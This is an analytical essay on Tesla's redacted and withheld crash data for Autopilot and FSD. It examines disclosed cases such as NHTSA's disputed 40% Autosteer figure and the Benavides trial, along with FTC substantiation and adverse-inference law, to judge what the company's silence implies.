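If Tesla turned down an audit on fair terms, its silence would be harder to excuse. In the cost model, lowering the cost from 0.3 to 0.02 reduces the share of silent companies from 60% to 4%, so silence suggests a very bad product. But if a quarter of buyers believe the advertising, 43% of companies still stay silent at the lower cost, including some whose products are nearly average. A refusal would therefore be strong evidence against Tesla's advertised ratio. It would also be some evidence that the driver-assistance system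 is dangerous, but far from proof.

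## What was found when withheld data came out

Withheld data that later came out offers another way to judge Tesla's silence. If Tesla was usually hiding bad news, most of these disclosures should have hurt the company. Some did, but others helped it. In the oldest case, the data discredited a celebrated safety claim without showing that the opposite was true.

### The 40% claim for Autosteer

In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without a recall. It wrote in its closing report that Teslas' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Elon Musk repeated the sentence on Twitter the same day.

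NHTSA had used data from Tesla on 43,781 cars. It compared how often their airbags deployed per mile before and after they received Autosteer, whether or not it was in use. It did not publish the number of crashes or miles, so nobody could check the result. Jalopnik's *Feds Can't Say Why They Claim Tesla's Autosteer Cuts Crashes* also pointed out that Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking only months before Autosteer, so some of any real improvement could have come from the automatic braking.

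Randy Whitfield, a statistician at the consultancy Quality Control Systems, requested the data on February 24, 2017. NHTSA promised an answer by mid-April but did not send one. Whitfield's firm sued in June, and in July NHTSA refused the request, saying release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It gave Jalopnik a similar refusal. *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019) reports that a federal judge found NHTSA's argument unpersuasive in September 2018. NHTSA then withdrew the confidentiality it had granted Tesla. It released the data that November, 641 days after the request, and Tesla did not publicly object.

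Quality Control Systems Corp. published its re-analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). Calculating crash rates before and after Autosteer requires each car's mileage when it received the software. Tesla had instead supplied the last mileage recorded before installation and the first recorded afterward, and for many cars one or both were missing.

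| Mileage known for the car | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before | Airbag crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Readings before and after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
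| Neither reading, so NHTSA assumed the car was sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The totals give 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a drop of 39%. But NHTSA had counted missing miles as zero. If Tesla recorded a car at 2,000 miles without Autosteer and next at 12,000 miles with it, NHTSA counted 2,000 miles before installation and ignored the following 10,000. For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, it counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles.

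These gaps were large enough to change the result. The second group had about 59 million uncounted miles, 2.6 times the miles counted before installation. If half of them were driven before Autosteer was installed and half after, the overall drop in the crash rate shrinks from 39% to about 21%. If all of them were driven before, the crash rate rises by 17%. The cars in the third row had also driven an unknown distance before Autosteer, and counting it would make the software look even worse.

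Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete mileage. Their rate of airbag crashes rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Whitfield's firm did not claim that this proved Autosteer dangerous and said it could not judge how trustworthy the data were. In its statistical model, cars that had driven farther were less likely to have had an airbag crash. This is the opposite of what one would expect and may mean the data were faulty.

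The 59% also rests on only 96 crashes, and chance could produce it even if the true increase were as small as 4%. Another bias probably exaggerates the rise, because cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer dropped out of the comparison. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before Autosteer, 83 were back on the road afterward, a surprisingly high share given how often such crashes write off a car.

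Tesla objected that the re-analysis had excluded all but 5,714 of the cars. That is a reasonable objection to the 59% increase, but it does not support the 40% reduction, which NHTSA got by including cars whose mileage it did not know. NHTSA's investigators did not respond when Whitfield's firm invited them to discuss its findings, and by May 2018 the agency was already calling its own assessment "cursory". Whitfield had worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, which is a reason to check the arithmetic, and anyone can do so with the released data.

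The best evidence on Autopilot from that period came from insurance claims. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled and no significant change in injury claims.

For nearly two years, secrecy kept outsiders from learning that the data did not support a figure NHTSA had calculated in Tesla's favor. Tesla may not have known how badly the agency had handled the missing mileage, but it knew which readings it had supplied, and it kept citing the figure.

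### The files leaked to Handelsblatt

In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt began publishing stories based on about 100 gigabytes of internal Tesla files. Tesla later said two former employees had taken the files. They included customer complaints from 2015 to early 2022. More than 2,400 of these were about cars accelerating on their own, and more than 1,500 were about braking. Handelsblatt also found instructions telling staff to give customers technical findings only verbally.

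The leak revealed how many complaints Tesla had received, but not how often its systems failed. Some drivers who report sudden acceleration have pressed the wrong pedal, so the 2,400 complaints don't show how many of the cars were at fault.

In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 Teslas after drivers complained that their cars slowed down for no reason. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported in July that NHTSA had closed it because the demonstrated hazard was low. The complaints could all have been true, since a car can brake unnecessarily many times and rarely cause a crash. But in NHTSA's judgment, it would have been wrong to infer a serious danger from the leaked braking complaints.

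The instructions to staff are more troubling than the complaint counts. A company can have good commercial reasons for keeping its files private, but they don't explain why it would avoid giving customers a written account of what happened to their own cars. Fear of lawsuits explains it better, though careful lawyers might recommend the same practice at a company with safe cars.

### What the taxi narratives revealed

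In May 2026, Tesla released 17 previously redacted narratives, covering every taxi crash reported up to then. Because the release was complete, it was the closest thing to a direct test of what the redactions hid. Most of the narratives were favorable to Tesla, because they showed that another vehicle had run into the taxi, not that the software had made an error.

Being hit by another driver is only weak evidence of good driving. Average drivers are blameless in about half of the two-car crashes where one driver is to blame. In 17 such crashes, they would be blameless in 11 or more about one time in six by chance. The narratives show that Tesla was not to blame for particular crashes, but they can't show that its taxis crash less often than people do.

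A car can also help cause a crash in which another vehicle hits it, for example by stopping in an unexpected place. The narratives give a clearer account of who hit whom than of why the taxi was where it was.

The bad news in the narratives was that remote operators had been driving the taxis in two of the crashes, a possibility few people had been asking about. That matters for Tesla's claims about autonomy, and it raises questions about how well a person can drive a car from an office. But a crash under remote control is poor evidence about FSD in a customer's car, where the driver is in the seat.

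### The house in Katy

In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a home in Katy, Texas, and killed the woman who lived there. The driver blamed the car, but Tesla said in a post on X that he was at fault. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The police report noted that he was not drunk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

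The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published its first findings on July 15. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at an intersection where drivers must turn right, and security video shows the car going straight. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

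The NTSB relied on data recovered from the car, so its findings do more than repeat Tesla's post, although Tesla is a party to the investigation. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) describes the findings as supporting Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. Anyone who had believed the driver or assumed that Tesla was hiding a software failure should have changed their mind.

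Some of the coverage then went too far in Tesla's favor. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) says in its headline that investigators found a human was steering. The NTSB's findings cover the accelerator and do not mention who was steering. The NTSB also has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the driver floored the pedal. If he did pass out, he might have pressed it without meaning to. Investigators may also ask whether a car with FSD on should accept full acceleration toward the end of a residential street.

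The NTSB has shown that Tesla told the truth about the pedal in the Katy case. But Tesla chose to release that data, so the case can't be used to infer what the withheld narratives contain.

### Matching redacted reports to deaths

Since August 2026, Electrek has been matching Tesla's redacted crash reports to deaths covered in the local news. It converts the time in the federal file to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the city and vehicle agree and that someone died. It accepts a match only if no other crash that month fits. It had confirmed nine matches by mid-October, and The Driven reported three more in November.

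In all nine cases, the original coverage had not mentioned driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, the press had described the car that struck and killed a motorcyclist only as "a sedan". It was a Tesla Model X, and Tesla had told NHTSA that its driver assistance was engaged. Police and reporters therefore miss some deaths in which the system was on, so counts of such deaths based on news reports will be too low.

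The matches are much weaker evidence of what caused the crashes. Electrek started from Tesla's driver-assistance reports, so every crash it matched had to involve the system, and it could not have found a pattern of deaths with the system off. Requiring a unique match also favors smaller places, where two fatal Tesla crashes in a month are unlikely.

Driver assistance can be engaged while the driver controls the car's speed, as in the Katy crash, where the driver was pressing the accelerator. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 mph with driver assistance "Verified Engaged", and its 23-year-old driver died. Police thought he might have had a medical emergency, but the row in the federal file would look much the same if the software had failed or if he had been pressing the accelerator.

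Two other crashes are harder to attribute to the driver's use of the pedals. In fatal crashes in Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in freeway lanes before being hit from behind. Florida troopers said they could not explain why the first car had stopped. The software may have failed by stopping for no reason. It may instead have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding, a safety feature Tesla designed, but one that would have left the driver in a very dangerous place. Tesla probably knows which happened, and it also has video of the Mesa crash.

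The best-documented match is a crash in Batavia, Illinois, on March 25, 2026. A Model Y turning left at 24 mph hit an oncoming pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. The title of Lambert (2026), *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, claims more than the federal report supports. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged but didn't publicly say which one. As in the Maryland crash, the left turn suggests FSD but doesn't prove it.

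The county prosecutor's office is now reviewing the Batavia crash. Electrek has asked police departments for their records, including any that show whether Tesla gave them its raw data or only its own interpretation. If released, the records could settle some of the cases. Until then, the matches are good leads and several deserve investigation, but they can't support an estimate of how often FSD kills people.

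### FSD in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility has produced the most damaging evidence, because the agency could demand data that Tesla withholds from the public. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes. By the time it finished that evaluation in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

NHTSA learned of some of the new crashes from Tesla's confidential answers. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists Tesla as the source for two of the nine crashes and crash reports or the news as the source for the other seven. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD had either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver too late. In each of them, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected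 it.

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust was degrading the cameras' view. According to NHTSA, that software did not detect common conditions of this kind, or gave no alert until just before the crash. This specific fault could plausibly contribute to crashes, because a driver who gets no warning has little reason to take over.

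The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day, seven months after the crash. Tesla later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine known crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that the other six would have happened anyway.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla's own analysis may be missing these crashes too, which would be no more reassuring than concealment, though less sinister.

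NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on March 18, 2026. The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from 2,410,002, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. On July 2 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it asked for:

- every internal message about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us"
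- monthly mileage since July 2024 for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- evidence for a "photon-counting" technique that Tesla had told investors eliminates the problem with glare

Tesla had given NHTSA the "Radar Saves Us" document earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title is weak evidence that somebody at Tesla thought radar would have prevented failures. Outsiders can't read the document, which could be an engineer's warning or an argument that Tesla tested and rejected.

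NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. One was Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The nine crashes are evidence against those statements even if FSD is safer than human driving overall.

Tesla had until August 12 to answer. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including those about the radar document and the crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to September 23. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since.

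Nine crashes are few compared with the 830 major collisions on FSD that Tesla counted in February 2026, so fixing this fault might barely change FSD's overall crash rate. A system can have a lower average crash rate than human drivers and still have a defect that justifies a recall.

### What the tally can bear

The six disclosures bear differently on Tesla's safety claims and on the danger of its cars:

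| Disclosure | How it came out | Effect on the safety claim | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosteer mileage | Lawsuit | Removed the basis for the 40% | Weak |
| Handelsblatt files | Leak | Little | Weak without rates |
| Taxi narratives | Tesla dropped its confidentiality claim | Helped on fault, hurt on autonomy | Little about customers' cars |
| Matched deaths | Reporters | Little | Unclear until the causes are known |
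| Poor-visibility crashes | NHTSA's demands | Hurt claims about "all conditions" | Strong, for one fault |
| Katy pedal data | Tesla, then the NTSB | Supported Tesla's account | None so far |

Counting the rows would be a mistake because these cases are not a random sample. Lawyers take cases they think they can win, such as Benavides, which went to trial in Florida in 2025. Leakers take files that alarm them, reporters look for deaths, and NHTSA investigates where it already suspects a defect. Tesla's own choices skew the sample the other way, toward crashes like the one in Katy.

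The effect can be very large. Suppose a company withholds 1,000 crash records, and its software was at fault in 100 of them. If each of those 100 has a 10% chance of coming out and each of the other 900 has a 1% chance, the public will see about 10 records of crashes where the software was at fault and nine where it wasn't. The software will be at fault in more than half of the crashes the public sees, although it was at fault in only a tenth of those withheld.

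Even without a random sample, the Autosteer case shows that confidentiality has protected at least one safety figure that the data did not support. The poor-visibility crashes show that redacted reports can contain a pattern pointing to a possible defect, and the taxi narratives show that redactions can also hide crashes that other drivers caused. It remains unknown how common each kind is among the nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla has reported.

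With fairly little work, NHTSA could draw 200 of Tesla's driver-assistance crash narratives at random, have its staff sort them by what went wrong, and publish only the totals, as federal law already allows. If the software had made the first mistake in 30% of the sample, the true share among all the narratives would probably be between 24% and 36%.

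## Who has to prove what

Suppose NHTSA did publish that sample, and it showed that the software had made the first mistake in 30% of the crashes. Tesla could keep selling FSD, because NHTSA would still have to show a defect. Buyers could fairly say that Tesla's advertised ratio remained unproven. The family of someone killed in one of the crashes would have to prove what caused that crash, and a percentage from 200 others would not help them much. Arguments about Tesla's silence often go wrong because people apply the burden of proof from one of these settings to another.

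### Selling the car

Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. NHTSA is auditing the Cybercab in part to determine whether Tesla decided for itself that some of those standards do not apply to its automated cars.

The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None sets a minimum for how well a Level 2 system drives, so FSD did not have to pass a federal driving test before Tesla sold it. If NHTSA thinks FSD drives dangerously, it has to show a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about broken wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government can do this by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without proving their engineering cause. The manufacturer can answer that owners abused the product in ways it could not have foreseen. Tesla would have difficulty using that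 defense in crashes where the driver stopped paying attention, because inattention is one of the best-known problems with driver assistance.

NHTSA rarely has to prove a defect formally, because carmakers nearly always agree to a recall first. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars over FSD's behavior at intersections and elsewhere, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. In April 2026 NHTSA ordered a recall of Chinese-made airbag inflators that had allegedly exploded in crashes. The law firm Sidley called this the agency's first recall order in decades.

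Tesla must answer NHTSA's questions, but it loses nothing in this process by telling the public nothing.

### Advertising it

When a company makes a factual claim about a product in an advertisement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats the claim as implying that the company has evidence for it. Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, set out in a 1984 policy statement, the company must have a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. An advertisement that lacks this basis can break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true.

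If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, such as a clinical trial, the company must have at least that. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence is enough. Tesla's finance chief and board chair called FSD ten times safer in 2025. They were addressing investors, so securities law may fit their remarks better than the FTC's rules do, but the same claim on a sales page would face this test:

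| Factor | Applied to "ten times safer" |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A precise number that buyers cannot check from experience |
| Product | Software that steers a car on public roads |
| Harm if the claim is false | Drivers may trust the system too much, and people may die |
| Benefit if the claim is true | Very large, since more drivers would use a system that prevents crashes |
| Cost of getting evidence | Low for crash rates, because Tesla already records miles and collisions |
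| What experts would expect | A comparison of similar crashes, cars and roads |

FSD's possible benefit is a reason not to demand perfect proof. If it prevented nine crashes in ten, waiting years for a flawless study would lead to deaths that FSD could have prevented. The other factors favor requiring strong evidence, and a weak comparison is hard to excuse when better crash rates would take little effort to produce.

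The FTC also considers what a reasonable buyer would take the claim to mean. Many people who read "ten times safer" would probably conclude that turning on FSD cuts their own crash risk by 90%. The statistic behind the remark mixed FSD with Autopilot and compared different kinds of crashes, so it was not a reasonable basis for that conclusion. Even if Tesla's later comparison with its own cars had supported a ratio of ten instead of about two, it would not have justified the earlier claim.

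If the FTC sues a company over its claims, the company has to identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC then has to prove that this evidence was inadequate. A company that produced nothing would probably lose. But the company has to give its evidence to the FTC, not the public, and the FTC can keep it confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that Tesla has no evidence just because they have not seen any. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over Tesla's safety figures.

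### The California ruling

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, has ruled on Tesla's marketing but not on its safety statistics. It filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. The DMV adopted the judge's proposed decision on December 16, 2025.

The ruling was based on the words "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and on a sentence from Tesla's marketing. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes the sentence, in which Tesla promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published it, and the DMV said they still could not. According to Electrek, the judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity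 to mislead consumers".

The DMV did not need to know how often the cars crashed to reach this conclusion. Calling a system self-driving is misleading if it needs a driver's attention, even if it is very safe with an attentive driver.

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla dropped the word from its California marketing and avoided both suspensions.

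Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing in its filing of February 13, 2026 that nobody could buy either system without seeing repeated statements that it did not make the car autonomous. It objected that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor", as KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported. The warnings are a reasonable point in Tesla's favor, but a buyer can read them and still come away with the impression the product's name gives. The court does not appear to have ruled on the suit.

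Tesla makes a similar argument against buyers who have sued it over its self-driving promises. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to break up the class action, arguing that there is no proof every member saw the disputed statement on its website. The ruling on that argument will affect how buyers can sue, but it will not show whether the statement was true.

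### Adverse inference

Courts can sometimes treat missing evidence as evidence against the party that should have produced it. An adverse inference is a court's permission to assume that evidence a party lost or kept back would have hurt that party. American courts generally require four things:

- a duty to keep the evidence or hand it over
- control of the evidence
- relevance to the dispute
- fault in losing or withholding it

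Courts differ on how much fault they require before lost evidence can be presumed unfavorable to the party that lost it. For electronic data in federal cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set a strict standard since 2015. The rule applies only if a party should have preserved the data for a lawsuit, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to remedy it. The judge may let jurors presume that the data were unfavorable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

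The committee that drafted the rule explained that data lost through negligence may have favored either side. Someone who deliberately destroys a file probably knows it is damaging, but a careless person can just as easily lose a helpful one.

Another part of the rule, 37(b), covers parties that disobey a court order to produce evidence. The judge can treat disputed facts as proven, exclude evidence or decide the case against the disobedient party.

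Judges sometimes impose the harshest penalties for destroying evidence. The self-driving company WeRide sued a rival, AllRide, and accused it of destroying evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) reports that the judge called the destruction "staggering" and struck AllRide's answer to the lawsuit. He then ordered a default against the company, so it lost without a trial on liability.

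### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in The Washington Post, describes a crash after which the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and other data. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data were corrupted.

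The investigator also testified that when he sought the data, a Tesla lawyer told him to write a letter and said he would tell him what to put in it. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) quotes this testimony and accuses Tesla of a cover-up, which goes further than the court did.

Benavides's family sued in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla responded when the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers using identification numbers for the car's Autopilot computer and for the trip. It found front-camera video and a diagnostic log but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

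In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Highway Patrol. That October their lawyers gave a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents to a hacker known as greentheonly. Within minutes of opening it, he found key crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along. According to Singleton Schreiber, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team said at trial that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but that he did not know how or why.

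The hacker's reconstruction from the data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through the Tahoe. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told jurors the video was "amazingly helpful" because it showed McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching.

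The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favor, or at least to treat the car as defective, because Tesla had withheld the data. She refused in April 2025 because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data willfully or tried to destroy them, and because the plaintiffs by then had everything they needed for the trial. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and made the company pay the costs it had caused. She applied Rule 37(b) rather than Rule 37(e), which would have been a poor fit because the data were no longer lost.

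Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to a later ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* The jury therefore decided whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers, not whether Tesla's advertising was fraudulent. Jurors still heard about the advertising because it could affect how safely consumers expected the car to perform.

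In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company.

In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It said he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla should have anticipated such drivers. They said the company should have monitored drivers with a camera and blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

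Tesla also argued that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was not relevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Missy Cummings, their main expert on liability, told the press afterward that she thought jurors had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. If she was right, the size of the award is weaker evidence about Autopilot than it seems.

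Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and business groups supported the appeal in July with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argued that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features, and that some of the features the plaintiffs wanted had their own risks, such as automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which could make cars stop for hazards that do not exist.

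The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict thrown out. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds the verdict, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August, and there appears to have been no decision since.

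The verdict concerns one crash and a version of Autopilot from 2019. If it stands, it is evidence that Tesla's design and warnings were inadequate for a foreseeable kind of misuse, but we can learn very little from it about how often FSD crashes in 2026.

Electrek's article also says that the judge in this case found Tesla's violations "willful", but that finding came from a different fatal-crash lawsuit, in a Florida state court. Judge Michael Robinson ruled in that lawsuit in October 2025 that Tesla had willfully or deliberately disregarded two orders to produce documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of testing records, photos and videos that July, nearly two years after the orders. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) quotes a description of the format as "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

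In 2026 another judge recommended an adverse jury instruction against Tesla in that case, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*. Tesla denied withholding anything intentionally. The case is a better example of adverse inference than Benavides, where the plaintiffs recovered the evidence and could show it to the jury.

### Do the redactions justify the same inference?

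Critics sometimes argue that Tesla's redactions should count against it in the way that missing evidence counts against a party in court. The redactions do not meet the conditions:

| Condition | Crash data in Benavides | Redacted crash narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Tesla had to produce the data for the lawsuit | Tesla must give the narratives to NHTSA but need not publish them |
| Control | Tesla had the data on its servers | Both Tesla and NHTSA have the narratives |
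| Relevance | They showed what the car had detected | They would help outsiders understand the crashes |
| Fault | The judge found negligence | A federal court has upheld the confidentiality claim |

Tesla has broken no rule by asking NHTSA to redact the narratives, so the legal inference does not apply here. But if a victim sues over one of these crashes, a judge can order Tesla to produce the narrative and the underlying data, under a confidentiality order if necessary, and can penalize the company if it refuses.

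Courts also protect some kinds of silence from this inference. In 2004 the federal appeals court that hears patent cases stopped letting juries assume that a company's legal advice was unfavorable just because the company kept it private. Under the old rule, companies had to give up attorney-client privilege to avoid looking guilty.

But a right to stay silent does not always rule out an inference from silence. In 1976 the Supreme Court accepted that the Constitution does not forbid drawing an adverse inference in civil cases when someone refuses to testify in response to evidence against them. By analogy, silence from Tesla about a specific, well-documented fault would deserve more suspicion than its blanket redaction of every report. NHTSA's findings about FSD in poor visibility point to such a fault, but Tesla has been slowly answering the agency's questions about them.

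Courts draw adverse inferences partly to punish and deter people who break rules by hiding evidence. Punishing a company that was entitled to keep its information private would be unfair. Courts also draw these inferences because people who hide evidence often have a reason to fear it. That reasoning doesn't depend on a broken rule, so anyone can use it outside a courtroom. But Tesla's redactions are so uniform that they are only weak evidence of danger.

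### Does a safety claim create a duty?

A better argument against Tesla starts from its public claims. Tesla chose to advertise that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions, and it wants people to rely on that number when they decide whether to buy the system and how far to trust it. Pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk without having chosen to. On this view, a company that makes such a claim should publish enough evidence for others to check it, even if it could otherwise have kept the evidence private.

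The FTC's doctrine matches part of this argument, since it requires companies to have evidence for their claims. Senators Markey and Blumenthal would go further by making companies give NHTSA the data and methods behind their safety claims. Neither requirement would necessarily let the public see the evidence. A duty to inform the public could still be fairly narrow, since totals and a fair comparison would be enough to support Tesla's ratio. If a company failed in this duty, it would be reasonable to disregard its claim but not to assume the opposite.

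The main objection is that such a duty would make companies say less. Tesla made a related argument in its Benavides motion, that liability for Elon Musk's forward-looking statements would discourage companies from making "visionary projections". The public would lose little if companies stopped advertising ratios they could not support, but companies might also withhold data that is useful but imperfect. Tesla's dashboard for European regulators has real gaps, which Tesla acknowledges in it. If publishing any figure had triggered a strict duty, Tesla might not have released the dashboard.

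The duty could also reward the wrong companies. A carmaker that never mentioned safety would owe the public nothing, even if its system were worse than that of a competitor that had to defend every number.

Requiring more proof for stronger claims would solve part of this. A company that reports only its own collisions and miles should have to define a collision and explain how it counted them. One that claims seven times fewer collisions than the average driver should also have to show that the comparison is fair. But a company could still avoid these requirements by saying nothing, unless NHTSA collected mileage from every carmaker and published crash rates itself.
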